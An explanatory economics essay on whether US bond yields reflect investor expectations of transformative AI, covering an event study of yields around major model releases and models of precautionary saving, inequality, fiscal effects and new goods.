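What investors say is an unreliable guide to how they trade. Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect of AI news in bond prices. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model, from the one behind the original ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Starting early makes sense because outside testers sometimes get a model before the public does, as when one evaluator received a version of GPT-4.5 a week ahead.

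On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so the change wasn't only due to expected inflation.

A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. One of its questions asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot skilfully and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases when the date moved earlier. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been chance.

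Yields didn't rise after the disappointing releases, as they should have if bond investors were simply reacting to the speed of AI progress, possibly because the releases weren't really bad news. On other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, even these releases made forecasters slightly more optimistic on average.

With only 30 releases, other news could have produced the pattern by chance. More than half of the dates fall in 2025, and the periods around them overlap so much that their lengths add up to over twice the number of trading days in the whole three years. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for the overlap and tested for chance in two ways. First, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years 5,000 times and counted how often yields moved as much. Then they kept the real dates and shifted the yield data backwards and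 forwards in time. The table gives the probability of a change this large if releases had no effect, corrected for examining many bonds.

| Test | 15 trading days before to 15 after | 30 trading days before to 30 after |
|---|---|---|
| Random release dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Yields shifted in time | 8.0% | 15.0% |

By the usual 5% standard, only one of the four results is significant. The fairest single figure for the first test is about 8%, since looking at two periods makes a chance finding more likely. The second test is weaker partly because it needs many months of later data, so it could use only 22 of the 30 releases. More reassuringly, the falls after good news remain when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any three releases, and when they allow for economic surprises, market volatility and the general tone of the news. The evidence is suggestive, and a few more years of releases could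 strengthen it or make it disappear.

If thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points all lasted, they would add up to three points, or somewhat less after allowing for overlap. But the 30-year real rate rose by about one point over roughly the same period, so either the falls faded after six weeks or something else more than offset them.

If the effect is real, bond investors respond to AI, and they seem to look further ahead than the hedge-fund trader suggested. The results are clearest for bonds of five to twenty years and weakest for one-year bonds. If investors had changed their expectations about only the next year or two, one-year yields would have moved the most. The results don't prove Jim wrong about January 2023, because all but one of the releases came later. They also don't show that investors are thinking about AGI. Investors might, for example, buy bonds after an impressive release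 because they expect layoffs followed by lower interest rates.

Under the Ramsey rule, news that brings transformative AI closer should raise real interest rates, but here it seems to have lowered them. This is a bigger problem for Halperin and his coauthors' argument than no change would have been. Economists have proposed several explanations, including a shift of wealth towards people who save more. If good news about AI lowers yields for any of these reasons, low yields can't count as evidence that investors think AGI is far away.

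A study by Björkegren (2026) builds on an earlier version of the same work. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it confirms that yields fall around the release of closed-weight models, which only the developer can run or copy, but finds that they rise around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta and DeepSeek released their leading models with open weights during the period, while the four companies in the main sample kept theirs closed. The contrast suggests that investors care about who will control an AI system and collect the profits, as well as how capable it is. If yields move in opposite directions for two equally capable models, they can't by themselves show how soon investors expect AGI.

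## Whether expecting AGI would raise interest rates

Bond yields seem to have fallen around the release of new AI models, although the Ramsey rule predicts that they would rise. That prediction may be wrong, since investors could understand AGI well, expect it soon, and save more because of it.

### Fear of ending up poorer

The simple Ramsey rule treats future growth as certain. When growth is uncertain, people also save in case things go badly. Economists call this precautionary saving, and it lowers the interest rate. Chow and colleagues give a formula for the case in which growth follows a bell curve. In the symbols used earlier, it is

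r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

where Var is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. Suppose σ is 1 and news about AI raises expected growth from 2% to 10%. That alone would raise the interest rate by eight points. But if the news also raises the standard deviation of yearly growth from almost nothing to 40 percentage points, the last term takes the eight points away again. The paper accordingly concedes that rates can fall after a shock that makes people richer in some futures and poorer in others.

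A bell curve describes AI badly, because the good outcomes are so much larger than the bad ones. A cruder example shows the effect better. Its probabilities are invented for illustration. Take an investor with a σ of 1 and a ρ of 1%. For this investor, a bond that pays one dollar (after inflation) in 30 years is worth

e^(−0.3) × the expected value of (consumption today ÷ consumption in 30 years)

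The first part accounts for 30 years of impatience at 1% a year, and the second for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more.

| What the investor expects in 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 1.8% a year | 2.8% |
| 50% chance of enormous wealth, otherwise steady growth | 5.1% |
| 50% chance of enormous wealth, 40% chance of steady growth, 10% chance of consuming 80% less than today | 2.0% |

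The investor in the last row thinks fabulous wealth is as likely as not, yet accepts a lower interest rate than someone who has never heard of AI. If consumption falls by 80%, an extra dollar is worth five times as much as it is today, so the one-in-ten chance of poverty accounts for about two-thirds of the bond's value. A chance of poverty of about 6.6% would be enough to cancel the effect of AI on the rate, or 0.7% if σ were 2.

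In a similar test in 2023, Halperin and colleagues added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053. They found that Cotra's timeline still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points, compared with about three points without it. But stagnation is far milder than poverty. If the unlucky investor in the example stayed at today's level of consumption, the rate would be 4.7%, not 2.0%. So the argument still holds when there is a risk that growth disappoints, but the test doesn't cover the risk of becoming much poorer.

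It would take something like a large nuclear war to cut average consumption in a rich country by 80%. But one person's consumption can fall that far while the economy booms, if AI takes their job and they own very little. The strength of the objection therefore depends mostly on who gets the gains from AI.

### Who gets the gains

Halperin and colleagues considered the possibility that only a small elite in Silicon Valley would become rich, giving everyone else good reason to save. They replied that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the elite's wish to spend early would still determine the interest rate.

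This assumes that the people who will be rich after AGI already own much of today's wealth. A founder whose fortune consists of shares in a private company may have few bonds to sell, and lenders won't lend much against wealth that may never come. Chow and colleagues themselves describe models in which people can't borrow freely and the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. In these models, expected growth raises the rate as much as in the Ramsey rule if each person's risk of losing income is unrelated to how the whole economy is doing. If that risk does depend on the economy, they say the relationship between growth and interest rates is more complicated, though growth still raises rates if nothing else changes. With AI, something else probably would change, because AI could destroy jobs as well as raise output.

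In an example from Chen (2026), *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden breakthrough in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor consumes 25% less. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.) The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the investor can't buy. The paper uses this to explain why shares in listed AI companies are so expensive, since they offer some insurance against the breakthrough. With the paper's σ of 4, its numbers also imply that a 1% yearly chance of the breakthrough lowers the one-year interest rate by roughly two points. If the investor received an equal share of the gains, the same chance would raise the rate by a little under one point.

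Halperin and colleagues also replied that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits throughout the economy. Such growth would certainly make redistribution easier to fund. After ten years the economy would be nearly 14 times as large, and if wages are about two-thirds of output now, the government could replace every lost wage with less than 5% of output. After only one year, though, it would need about half of output. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin called redistribution "a really hard problem". He hoped that institutions would manage it but had no clear picture of how, so a worker deciding how much to save today can hardly rely on it.

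### Maresca's two models

Caleb Maresca, the economist who objected to Jakob's argument about abundance, has built two models of how people would save if they expected AI to take over human labour. Interest rates rise sharply in one and fall in the other.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that at some uncertain date AI will replace all workers, their wages will go to whoever controls the AI, and productivity growth will jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. A household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives, and the parameter λ (lambda) sets the strength of this effect. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and at higher values it gets more than 10% more. Maresca calculated interest rates for two sets of forecasts, one based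 on Cotra's and one on Metaculus's.

| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

In Maresca's model, rates rise because households compete to own capital before AI arrives. Owning bonds doesn't help them compete, so nobody will lend unless the interest makes up for the capital they could have bought with the money. The households are identical and save the same amount, so none gains an advantage, and all consume less while they wait. At first they save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They accumulate so much capital that its ordinary return falls, even as the interest rate on bonds stays high.

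The result depends on the assumption that only capital counts, but the owner of a Treasury bond can sell it and buy shares the same day. If bonds counted too, lenders would no longer need compensation for falling behind, and the extra saving would lower the interest rate along with the return on capital.

Maresca's 2026 model drops the assumption that households are identical. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the paper's abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

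The large premium on shares suggests why. Investors in this model could earn more than 20% a year on shares, so anyone who accepts almost nothing on a safe asset must badly want safety. That makes sense if people differ, because AI can then make the economy richer while ruining some of them. In the 2025 model everyone ends up with an equal share of a booming economy, so nobody needs that insurance, and holding a bond only leaves its owner behind in the race.

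Halperin has said that growth of 10% or more would certainly push rates up a lot. Maresca's second model is a counterexample, but it may not extend to the 30% growth that Halperin and his coauthors use as a benchmark, because faster growth leaves fewer people poorer for long. Someone whose share of the economy halves needs almost seven years to be as well off as before at 11% growth, and less than three at 30%.

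### High savers and public finances

Even if nobody fears poverty, rates could fall because the gains go to people who save a lot. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer because they value wealth for its own sake. In the long run the interest rate is

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

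where W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) is how strongly they want to hold on to it. If ρ is 4% and θW grows from 1 to 3, the rate falls from 2% to 1%. Workers get a smaller share of income but higher wages, because firms also install more ordinary equipment for them to use.

The economy reaches this state only after an investment boom, during which interest rates rise. The boom happens because investors overestimate the returns on AI. If they realise this too soon, the economy returns to where it started. If they realise it late enough, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and interest rates settle at a lower level than before the boom.

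Some recent news fits the boom phase. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that investors increasingly preferred to lend to AI companies rather than the US government, although it also attributed rising yields to inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve and the government's own debt. According to a Reuters column, Barclays and the Institute of International Finance expect AI investment to raise the natural rate of interest.

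A 30-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the period, so it reflects both a boom and what follows. If investors expected short-term rates to be two percentage points above normal for five years and then one point below normal for 25, the yield would be half a point lower than normal. Investors could therefore expect AI to have a large economic effect and still accept a low yield on long-term bonds, but only if they expected the effect to end. In Caballero's equation for the interest rate, each percentage point of consumption growth adds one point to the rate, so growth of 30% a year would add 30 points, while the desire to hold wealth can at most bring the long-run rate down to zero.

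Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, explain the falling yields by the state of the government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, while most spending depends on things like the number of retired people. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, a decade in which productivity growth is 0.1 points lower each year costs the government $572 billion in revenue and saves it only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which makes Treasury bonds a safer investment. The economists estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower ordinary yields by about 0.7 points. (A later passage in the same post implies a full point.)

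Ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points in the fifteen days around the 17 model releases that brought good news. On this estimate, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 percentage points a year to produce that fall. So for the fiscal explanation to hold, bond investors must take AI into account, but they need not expect it to be transformative.

Lustig and colleagues' argument is also consistent with the Ramsey rule, since they assume that real rates rise one for one with productivity growth in the long run. They argue that ordinary yields fall anyway because investors expect less inflation, demand less reward for the risk of holding long-term debt, and value Treasury bonds more as a safe asset. Lower expected inflation can't explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, though the other two reasons might. But if investors expected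 growth of 30%, real rates would rise by far more than these effects could offset. The gain to bondholders is also uncertain, because Congress could give the money away, as it did when the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

PIMCO combines the fiscal explanation with precautionary saving and argues that AI may lower rates over the medium term even if it eventually makes the economy grow faster. This is plausible if AI adds a few percentage points to growth, and it makes a moderate AI boom very hard to detect in bond yields.

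### Goods that don't exist yet

An extra dollar matters less to rich people because they have already bought the things they most want. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that new inventions can prevent this. Halperin retold Trammell's example on the Future of Life Institute Podcast: a member of the Mongol Golden Horde could do little with extra money except buy another horse, whereas people today have many more things to spend it on. If AI is about to produce something worth waiting for, such as medicine that adds decades to life, people may save for it, and interest rates may fall.

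Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes a similar argument by Nicholas Decker. Goods can get better as well as cheaper, as televisions have. If they improved enormously while their prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy more satisfaction later than it does now, so people would save more. This is less convincing for inflation-linked bonds, because statisticians try to count a better television at the same price as a price cut. The bond therefore pays fewer dollars as quality improves. Decker's argument works to the extent that official inflation figures miss the improvement, as they easily can when a product is entirely new.

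Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods kept an extra dollar just as valuable as people got richer, the prospect of aligned AI wouldn't affect interest rates, although the prospect of extinction would still raise them. They say the same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with other people's. If everyone became richer together, nobody would feel richer or have a reason to save less. Few people are that competitive, so this is more a theoretical exception than a likely reason for low rates.

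Halperin told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that new goods were one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis, but he wasn't persuaded. Faster growth has gone with higher interest rates in the past, even though people were constantly inventing new things. He also thought that people in a world of 30% growth would be rich enough to buy the new goods without having saved for them. Someone who earns $60,000 now would earn about $830,000 after ten years if their income kept pace with the economy, and could probably pay for life extension from that income.

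But if AI replaced that person and their income stayed at $60,000, savings might be the only way to pay, so Halperin's answer again depends on the gains being widely shared. The historical evidence comes from periods when growth was a few percent a year, and Halperin knew of no definitive study of how much of that growth came from new goods rather than more of the old ones. He thought it very plausible that AI would favour new goods more than past technologies did.

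Trammell doesn't think the argument refutes the inference from interest rates. He thinks that an extra dollar still becomes less valuable as people get richer, although new goods have slowed the decline, and that most investors who foresaw an AI boom in their own consumption would expect the same to happen again. Nobody can read investors' beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates, but he still counts low rates as evidence that most investors don't expect it soon.

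### Thrifty savers in Asia

The economist Seth Benzell, commenting on the 2023 essay, suggested that thrifty savers in Asia who lend to the rest of the world could hold interest rates down whatever investors believe about growth. Halperin and his coauthors answered that this could lower their estimate by one percentage point at most. In their model, greater thrift means a lower ρ, and they assumed that ρ, which starts at 1%, couldn't go below zero.

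Benzell didn't accept that limit, because people may care more about having money in old age than now. Someone who gives twice as much weight to consumption 30 years from now has a ρ of about −2.3% a year, which would lower the rate by more than three points instead of one. The paper's model excludes this because its households live forever and would keep putting off their spending if they valued the future more than the present, whereas real savers spend the money when they grow old.

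The three-point bound is as large as the increase that Cotra's timeline produces in the model's 30-year rate, so it matters when comparing the model's prediction with the actual rate. It matters less for changes over time, because Asian households were saving heavily long before investors had heard of AGI. It is also much too small to offset the 13 points that the model adds for a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years.
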